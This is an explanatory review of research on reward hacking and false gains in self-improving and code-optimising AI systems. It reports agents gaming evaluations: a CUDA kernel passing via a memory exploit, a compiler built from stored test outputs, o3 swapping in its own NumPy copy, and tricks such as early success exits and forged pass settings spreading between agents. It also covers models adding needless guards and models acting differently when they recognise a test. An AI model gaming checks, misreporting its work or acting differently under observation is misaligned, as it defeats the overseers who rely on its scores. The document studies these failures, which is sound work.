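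| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for modifying it | The language models, choice of parents, tasks and scoring |

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) says that the fixed tasks and the outer selection and evaluation limit the recursion in *Hyperagents*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues agree, but add that keeping these parts fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable. They withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that this "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". An agent could still exploit the training tasks and so be more likely to be chosen as a parent. The held-out test would reveal the false gain only at the end. They have also tried letting the system revise the rule for choosing parents, with preliminary results.

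Other successors differ in how much of the evaluation they keep outside the self-improvement loop. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, a reviewer agent gives an early opinion before the full Polyglot evaluation. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent, so part of the evaluator is inside the loop. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Scores have also risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot for a system that uses a newer language model. The models differ so much that these scores are weak evidence of which design improves itself best.

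### Fixes for failures that never happened

A loop can also keep a worthless change without any gaming. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that add guards to an agent's harness, such as a filter that blocks illegal moves in a game. The models read records of simple board games and chose from four guards. One blocked a "special-rule violation", which stood for an illegal castling move. In most of the records, no such violation occurred and every move was labelled legal.

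The models added this guard in none of the 60 runs where the records had no striking features. When some games happened to repeat a square, they added it in 15 of 60 runs and cited the harmless repetition as a violation. They added it every time a real violation was present. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 false cases, and two of the five models produced none, so the overall rate is a poor guide to language models in general.

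The false guards appeared only when the pattern resembled a familiar board-game rule, the instructions implied that the games contained failures, and the list of rules was not described as complete. Adding a sentence that described the list as complete reduced the rate to 0 in 60, as did using more neutral instructions. Patterns that resembled no known rule, such as moves to the corner squares, produced no false guards in 180 runs.

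Wang, Chen and colleagues then put the models in a loop that could add guards but not remove them. The loop kept any addition that did not lower the score, which was the share of games without a remaining failure. The unnecessary guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after one round and in 11 after four. This happened even though the instructions were neutral and the models could see that the score was already perfect. Under a stricter rule that required the score to rise, the guard was still accepted twice because it was in the same batch as a useful fix.

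They say that this is not reward hacking, and they are right under the definition of gaming used here, since the useless guard never raised the score. The harm was unnecessary code, which the loop could not detect because removing the guard would have left the score the same. When the loop was changed to accept a guard only if the model cited a failure that an exact check confirmed, it always rejected the useless guard and always accepted the useful ones.

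A loop that can also delete code would be less prone to the problem. When the researchers showed models the useless guard again, the models removed it 88% of the time. The experiment used a toy game in which an exact check was possible. A real coding agent has no exact list of the failures that can occur, so its loop would need another way to tell a precaution from a fix for a problem that does not exist.

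## How often does a coding agent's score rise without the code getting better?

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that appeared to make some machine-learning code 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside programmers found that one of its most impressive results was slower than the original code. Much of the evidence on how often gaming occurs comes from systems like this one, which improve other programs but don't rewrite themselves.

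### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. Kernels are small programs that do the arithmetic of machine learning on those processors. The researchers tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Language models first translated each task into a kernel, and a test checked that its output matched PyTorch's. The models then wrote faster versions in batches. For each batch, they received up to five earlier kernels that had passed the test, ordered from slowest to fastest.

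On 186 of the tasks, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52x. For a few operations, the reported speed-up was 50x or more. Sakana's announcement emphasised the largest speed-ups, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes its claim of kernels "as high as 10—100x faster".

Users on X soon tested the kernels themselves. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown from a kernel Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle mistake in Sakana's code and said that getting wildly different results from two benchmark runs should have made the developers stop and think.

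Sakana admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the statement, in which the company also apologised to its readers. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, describes a trick that fits this account. The test program runs the PyTorch version and then the new kernel. If the kernel does nothing, the memory where its output should go may still hold PyTorch's correct answer. The test then compares that answer with itself, so the kernel passes with a very short running time.

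The loop could then have made the problem worse, because a kernel that did nothing would often have been the fastest to pass, and the models would have treated it as the best example to build on.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia article, quotes him as saying that the true gains would be closer to 10% to 100%. In September, a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented a newer version of the system. The new version's average speed-up was 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49x without the tasks that had exploitable faults. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50x to 120x.

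A minority of tasks can distort an average this much. If 40 of the 200 tasks were faulty, they would have had to average about 9.7x to raise the overall figure from 1.49x to 3.13x. The original median of 1.52x would have been much less sensitive to a few absurd values, but it isn't directly comparable with the revised average because the models and tasks also changed.

Some of the genuine speed-ups depended on input size. Lange, Sun and colleagues optimised each kernel for inputs of one size and then timed it on others. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on the new sizes, but one for a more complex part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

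The false results also stayed in circulation. Sakana had released its kernels as a public archive, and a year later *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive as a comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had a reviewer check the fastest kernel marked correct. If it gamed the test or just called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest.

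### KernelBench's own faults

KernelBench made some of these false gains easy. METR's quality filters removed 43 of its tasks. In some, the correct output was so close to zero that errors were hard to detect. In others, the output hardly changed when the input did.

One kind of task was to average the output of a softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. That average is always 1/n, so a kernel can return 1/n without reading its input. No held-out test could catch this, because the answer is always correct. The speed-up is real, but it doesn't show whether the system can write a good kernel for useful work.

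Timing was another weakness. Dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between fast and slow code. The Stanford lab enlarged the inputs until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. It also lists common ways a model can game the benchmark, such as calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel, writing a kernel but never using it, or running the computation in a separate queue that the timer doesn't cover.

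The lab recommends comparing each result with the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second at the precision in the lab's example, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is shorter, something is wrong. This check would expose most kernels that do nothing, but not a false gain of 20% on code that was initially slow.

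### Public gains without private gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, measured how often an optimisation raised a public score, which the agent could see, without raising a private one. The paper came from the team at Weco AI that later built SpecBench.

The team used 43 KernelBench tasks and ten from ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling, packing and graph problems. On KernelBench, the public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. On ALE-Bench, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered the full set. At each of 100 steps, the agent edited the code, ran the public test and chose which version to develop next. The team tested five configurations, a plain search and four that added different amounts of self-criticism, and ran every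 combination of model, task and configuration three times.

Across all the experiments, 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations improved the public score but not the private one. The rates with the plain search were as follows.

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

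Claude had the highest rate on one benchmark and the lowest on the other, so the results don't show that any of the models is generally more prone to gaming. The ALE-Bench rates are also imprecise, with margins of error as large as 19 points.

The KernelBench rate probably overstates gaming. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of a model's training time, and an agent makes it 1.5 times faster. Training then takes 98% + 2%/1.5 = 99.3% of the original time, a gain of less than 1%. Small variations between runs could hide that gain and lead the study to label a real improvement as reward hacking. The study also applied the label whenever the private test failed to run. Some kernels rightly failed because they prevented the model from learning, but other failures could have been ordinary bugs.

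On ALE-Bench, the team describes the problem as overfitting to the public cases. That may include honest methods that happened to suit those cases.

### Does a longer search make it worse?

The workshop study also reports a rise on KernelBench from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100 in what its abstract calls the percentage of reward hacking. The main text describes this figure as the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, which may be why the final figure is lower than 73.8%.

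The team suggests that early steps find most of the real improvements and that later ones increasingly find exploits. This is plausible, but the rise in false gains could have a simpler cause. An agent can't have a false gain until it has a public gain, and more agents will have a public gain after 100 steps than after 10. Suppose 35% of runs had a public gain at step 10 and 77% at step 100, and three-quarters of these gains were false at both points. The share of runs with a false gain would rise from 26% to 58%, even though later gains were no less reliable than early ones.

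Either way, a longer search will produce more false gains. But to show that later gains are less trustworthy, the team would have to report the share of public gains that were false at each step.

### Asking agents to criticise their own work

The other four configurations used what the team calls retrospection. The model reviewed its edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, the search included the warning in later prompts. The scoring and the tests stayed the same. In three configurations, the review followed a fixed share of steps, chosen at random. In the fourth, it followed every new best public score.

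| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps seemed to help on KernelBench, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. It's hard to think of a reason for this pattern, so chance may account for part of the drop. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since a sudden jump is often suspicious, but it gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench.

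A review can help only if the model recognises the problem and acts on the warning. On KernelBench, the model could look for obvious faults, such as a kernel that works for only one input size. On ALE-Bench, a method that overfits the public cases may look like a good one. On both benchmarks, the search still kept whatever raised the public score.

### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues then built SpecBench to measure the problem in larger programs. Its 30 tasks have reference solutions ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests combine the features, but only in ways the specification already requires. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while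 one held-out test may need all three.

One of the programs that Zhao and colleagues tested was a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 45 of the 46 visible tests (97.8%) and 249 of the 299 held-out tests (83.3%), a gap of 14.5 percentage points.

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues combined three search methods with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that used several other models. Across about 2,000 runs, nearly every combination got close to full marks on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied much more. With all three search methods, Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones.

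Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues think the main cause is that the parts of a larger program can interact in many more ways, while the number of visible tests barely grows.

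The most extreme example was another C compiler, this time from Codex. The agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results. It then wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised each test program and returned the saved output instead of translating the code. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of only 10 points. The search method, AIDE, chose the program of saved answers over it because that program passed 97% of the visible tests.

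Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. With Autoresearch, which works on one version at a time and keeps the best so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat, but with Codex, Autoresearch produced the largest final gap of the three methods. These results support the workshop study's warning that more search doesn't solve the problem, though the gap did not grow steadily with every method.

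Showing the agents better tests also had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let them see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. They suggest that better tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

### What the gap measures

The gap includes brittle code as well as cheating. Zhao and colleagues read samples of the code and found that deliberate exploits like the saved answers were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases that the program didn't handle.

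The supervised C compiler shows how a gap can arise without any attempt to pass the visible tests. Its developers had never used SpecBench and had worked with a different collection of more than 900 C programs, all valid. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three inputs to a function that takes two. Nearly all of its 14.5-point gap came from these cases. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the earlier tests included no invalid programs, but it seems more natural to call the compiler incomplete.

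Even so, 14.5 points is well below the median gap of 55 points between visible and held-out scores for agents using AIDE on the same task. Harder held-out tests can explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it in those runs. The rest could still come from brittle work rather than cheating.

A small gap can also mislead. Some agents had a gap of zero on the compiler task because their programs didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. The gap is therefore useful only alongside the held-out score.

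The breadth of the measure also helps explain why stronger models did better. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had smaller gaps because they passed more of the held-out tests. Rank and colleagues had concluded the opposite about cheating on PostTrainBench, where their most capable agent had the most flags. Both findings could be right, since a stronger model may write more complete programs and also be better at finding exploits, but SpecBench can't separate these effects.

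Reading the code may be a better way to count deliberate exploits than running a second set of tests. Zhao and colleagues note that Gabor and colleagues found language-model judges more accurate than held-out tests at detecting reward hacking.

Weco AI also has a commercial interest in this subject. It builds agents that optimise code, and its product AIDE is one of the three search methods compared. The results don't obviously favour AIDE, since it selected the program of saved answers. But Weco chose the tasks, the tests and the definition of reward hacking, so an independent replication would be valuable.

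The agents in both studies improved programs that other people might use, rather than rewriting their own code. The workshop paper's title calls them "self-improving", a loose use of the term that Chen and colleagues object to. The rates show how often selection on a visible score can go wrong, but not how often a self-modifying agent keeps a change to its own code that only appears to be an improvement.

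### GSO's audit of faster software

GSO is a benchmark in which agents try to speed up real software libraries. An agent succeeds if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speed-up. GSO's developers noticed more and more suspicious patches, so they built a detector. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria, then asks several times whether the agent gamed the benchmark and takes the majority answer. The developers checked hundreds of verdicts by hand while adjusting the detector.

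The rate depended heavily on which attempts were counted. On average, the detector flagged about 30% of all attempts. About 18% of all attempts passed the correctness tests but were flagged, and only 1% to 5% were flagged after also meeting the 95% speed requirement. Most of the exploits were too crude to match an expert's work. The rest still changed the rankings, and o3 dropped from second place to sixth.

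Some cases were plain tampering. Asked to speed up NumPy, a library for numerical work, o3 added a file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy containing o3's own fast functions. As a result, the benchmark never ran the code o3 was supposed to improve.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited a gap in the tests when it had to speed up a check for whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. Its version looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program would return rows 0 to 4, which include row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never expose the mistake.

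A third case is harder to judge. For 16-bit numbers, GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of answers. The table covers all 65,536 such numbers, and other inputs still go to the original function. GSO's developers call this gaming because it speeds up only one case that some of the tests use. But the answers are right, and someone who works with 16-bit numbers might welcome the change. The developers concede that what counts as reward hacking can be surprisingly ambiguous.

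The workshop study's 73.8% and GSO's 1% to 5% could both be accurate, because the workshop study counts any public gain that did not carry over to a harder use, while GSO counts only suspicious patches good enough to be recorded as successes. The rate can also vary greatly with the tasks. METR's figures for o3 were 30% on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another.

### Can one agent pass gaming on to another?

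An improvement loop often shows a model earlier solutions, as the AI CUDA Engineer did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn to game their evaluations from such examples.

Researchers first trained small open models on synthetic documents about how the testing software worked, then on programming problems with a faulty evaluator. A program could pass by ending the test early with a success code, by returning an object that compared as equal to anything, or by adding a settings file that made failed tests count as passes. The models learned to use these tricks while training on the problems.

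Hu and colleagues counted a program as gaming only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the faulty evaluator and failed a strict one. This measure is much narrower than SpecBench's gap. It excludes brittle code, but also the programs some models wrote that stored the test answers.

They then gave other models 3, 5 or 10 programs written by a trained model as references. The references had all passed the faulty evaluator and came from other tasks, so these models couldn't copy an answer. The table shows how often some of them then gamed the evaluator.

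| Model | 3 references, settings file | 10 references, settings file | 10 references, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

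The settings file spread more easily, perhaps because it looks more like an ordinary part of a software project than a command that ends the program early. Most of the open models hardly ever copied either trick, but that doesn't show that they are more honest, since some may not have been capable enough to use it. GPT-5.5 is a better example of restraint because it is a capable model and its rate stayed below 1%.

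The result depended on the trained models' habits. Models that had only read the documents, or only gone through the training, passed on almost nothing.

In a further experiment, each agent received the previous agent's passing programs as references, and only the first agent saw the trained model's work. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the tricks. On hard tasks, several models kept using the tricks after the trained model's programs were no longer among the references. In one chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the early exit more and more often, and justified it more frequently and more persuasively.

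A short calculation shows why hard tasks matter. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs use a trick, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees one with a trick is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then uses the trick itself, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when it sees no tricks. The new share of tricks among passing programs is then roughly

new x = (kθ/u) × x

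The share grows if the number of references times the chance of copying (kθ) is greater than the honest success rate (u). With five references and a 10% chance of copying, kθ is 0.5. On easy tasks with an honest success rate of 80%, a share of 2% falls to about 1.3% in the next round. On hard tasks with an honest success rate of 30%, the same share rises to 3.3% in the next round and 5.6% in the one after.

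Hu and colleagues analysed these quantities in general, but their agents wrote solutions to programming problems rather than rewriting themselves. As in their chains, each version of a self-modifying agent starts from code that has already passed a test. An exploit could therefore spread from version to version in a similar way if the evaluator kept accepting it and real improvements were rare.

### Rates in newer models

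Developers have begun to report their own measurements. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed the tests in 37.5% of cases on programming problems with no legitimate solution, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged gaming, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

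Mythos Preview had the lowest rates of any Claude model up to then. On an impossible problem, a model can only fail or game the test, so these rates should be much higher than on ordinary work. The prompt seems to have helped Mythos Preview more than Opus 4.6, which suggests that newer models follow such instructions better.

An outside test in November 2026 found a further drop in cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in two of the test environments. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

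The reason for the drop is less clear. In one of the two environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On a separate task that was not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program, and it moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed part and tailored its code to the test cases. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

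If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its measured cheating rate will be lower than its rate in ordinary use. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for hardly estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

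Anthropic has also written that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce during training as models advance. The company says it is trying to fix or remove the training environments that reward it.

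## What happens when a model judges its own answers?

Most of the systems described so far got their scores from external tests. A language model can also score itself, without known correct answers or human reviewers. It can grade each answer, answer a question several times and reward the most common answer, or reward the answers it was most confident in, meaning those whose words it gave the highest probability. All three methods can improve a model at first, but agreement and confidence often keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

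### Training on self-awarded grades

The best-known method that uses written grades is self-rewarding training, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers and trained the model to favor the higher-graded one. The new model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

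After two such rounds, the model won 20.4% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, up from 9.9%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model's grading also seemed to improve, as it agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

It's hard to tell how much of the gain was real. The answers more than doubled in average length, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and their judgments showed the same trend as GPT-4's. But people can also favour long answers. On tests with fixed answers, scores mostly stayed level or fell slightly, for example from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths problems. The paper leaves open whether reward hacking can happen in this setting.

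Despite its name, the loop also relied on other models. A different model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions during training to help decide when to stop. There were only two self-graded rounds, which would have shown little of a failure that builds up slowly.

### Essays that only the judge liked

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that a model's grades differed clearly from human grades in an experiment that involved no training. One copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays while another graded each version and suggested changes, both following the same written criteria. They started with 23 essays by real applicants and went through five rounds of revision. Three human graders then scored each essay by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

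The model judge's scores climbed well above the human graders' scores. The graders saw little lasting improvement and thought the essays got worse in the last round. They agreed strongly with the judge only about grammar and punctuation.

The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it saw a single essay with no history, so poor judgment of essays can't be the whole explanation. Pan and colleagues therefore varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of rounds, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

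Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and with only 23 essays in each setting they could have missed a moderate difference. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds, so stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Neither copy of the model changed during the experiment, so the false gains were limited to the essays.

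### Do models prefer their own work?

Models tend to grade themselves generously. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a range of models score their own answers from 1 to 10, and every model gave 10 most often.

If a model scores all its answers two points too high, their ranking stays the same, so a training loop that compares them is unaffected. But if almost every answer gets full marks, the loop has little basis for choosing among them. A bias toward some kinds of bad answer, such as overlong ones, is more serious because training then produces more of them.

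A model's preference for its own work matters more when it compares that work with someone else's. The evidence that models have this preference is mixed. Pan and colleagues cite one study that found only limited signs of it, and another in which models favoured machine-written answers over human ones more than human raters did. The AI Scientist's reviewer showed no sign of scoring the system's papers generously.

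### Rewarding the commonest answer

For problems with short answers, a vote among the model's own answers can replace grading. Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets 12, 12, 15, 12, 9, 15, 12 and 20. The most common answer is 12, so the four samples that gave it earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Training then makes 12 more likely. This has the same effect as using correct labels if 12 is right, but if the answer is 15, training reinforces the mistake and discourages the two correct samples.

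Now suppose the model answers 7 to every problem. All eight samples agree, so all eight earn 1, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1, which no honest method can exceed. The reward also stops changing the model, because each update depends on how far a sample's reward is from the group's average, and that difference is now zero.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how agreement builds on itself. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training on one vote ran to completion, the new probability would be

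new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. If e^(1/β) is 2, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89. Real training goes only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is correct.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong because of unlucky sampling from votes that are wrong because the model favors a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote of nine samples is wrong about 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

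### When voting helped and when it collapsed

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model by rewarding it for matching its own most common answer, then tested it on other competition problems. Its accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of a model trained on correct answers.

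The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when the model was trained on correct answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept producing gains. As accuracy collapsed, the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, much like the model that always answers 7. A similar collapse occurred when the researchers trained for longer on one of the easier sets.

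Shafayat and colleagues then took the votes from a fixed copy of the original model. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy. This supports their explanation, because the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing the fixed copy's votes. Training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also delayed the collapse considerably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, which is a likely reason for the delay.

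He and colleagues tested the problem more widely on a small Qwen model, comparing majority vote with four rewards for confidence. All five improved the model and then made it worse. Extensive tuning only delayed this collapse, to about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings.

The type of failure depended on how the reward measured confidence. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If each word has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 words scores 0.35 and one of 100 words scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority vote or a measure called self-certainty declined more slowly.

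*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that the outcome depends on the model. Only a model specialised in maths stayed stable when the reward was majority vote, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority vote did about as well on coding and general-knowledge tests after their maths had collapsed as before. Their reasoning remained mostly orderly, and they seemed to have learned mainly to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end. Models trained on confidence instead came to use a very small set of words.

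In experiments by He and colleagues, training did not collapse within 600 steps on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but it did on sets of 512 or more. For one run, they chose 32 problems on which the model's original majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model soon gave those wrong answers consistently, yet it still improved on other tests.

### Why do wrong votes help at all?

A model can improve by training on labels it generates itself, even when some of them are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way each training step adds together the changes from a whole batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The changes from correct labels partly shared a common direction, while those from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely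 cancelled out.

To test this, the researchers corrupted correct labels in two ways and compared the direction of each resulting model update with that of the update from the correct labels, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the value at about 1. Flipping 20% according to answer length reduced it to 0.29, because those errors all pushed the model one way.

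Voting also fixed some problems that the model had not trained on. Of 66 hard test problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance would explain. On the full test of 500 problems, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with correct labels.

These runs used only one model and were too short to show a collapse, but the same reasoning may explain why collapse happens. When a model starts to give the same answer to many different problems, its errors become correlated, so they add up.

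### A collapse that was not gaming

A model's performance can also collapse when something other than the model scores its answers. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, using rewards from a grader that ran its code. In one long run, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Shorter runs, chained together and repeated with several random seeds, showed the same rise and fall in models of two sizes.

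The score the model was training to raise fell along with its ability, so this is not gaming. In the majority-vote collapses, the score rose as the answers got worse. Lin attributes the decline to over-optimisation, in which continued training leaves the model relying on a few brittle habits and damages its general ability to write code. Penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version did not prevent the decline.

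The damage was hard to undo. When Lin restarted training from the version at step 50, the model was solving 81% of problems 20 steps later, but when Lin restarted from the version at step 150, it ended at 0%.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable with an external grader, since the models that Shafayat and colleagues trained on correct answers kept improving. Lin's training method may contribute to the collapse, although a more stable method still lost about 17 points from peak to end in each short run. When a self-improving model gets worse, it's worth checking whether its proxy score rose or fell before calling the failure reward hacking.

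### The generation-verification gap

A model can benefit from grading its own answers only if it tends to give good answers higher grades than bad ones. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after checking them, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right. When it checks them, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 13 points. In general, if the model's accuracy is p and it accepts a share a of its right answers and b of its wrong ones, the gap is

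gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

This is positive only when a is greater than b. If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, filtering them achieves nothing.

Checking an answer is not always easier for a model than producing one. The smallest models that Song and colleagues tested had a gap of zero or less on maths problems with nearly every method of checking. Even a model with 72 billion parameters had a gap below one point on trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against.

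More surprisingly, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers to small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one. One of these models solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it kept after checking were correct. Smaller models apparently could not apply even the simple rules for checking a grid.

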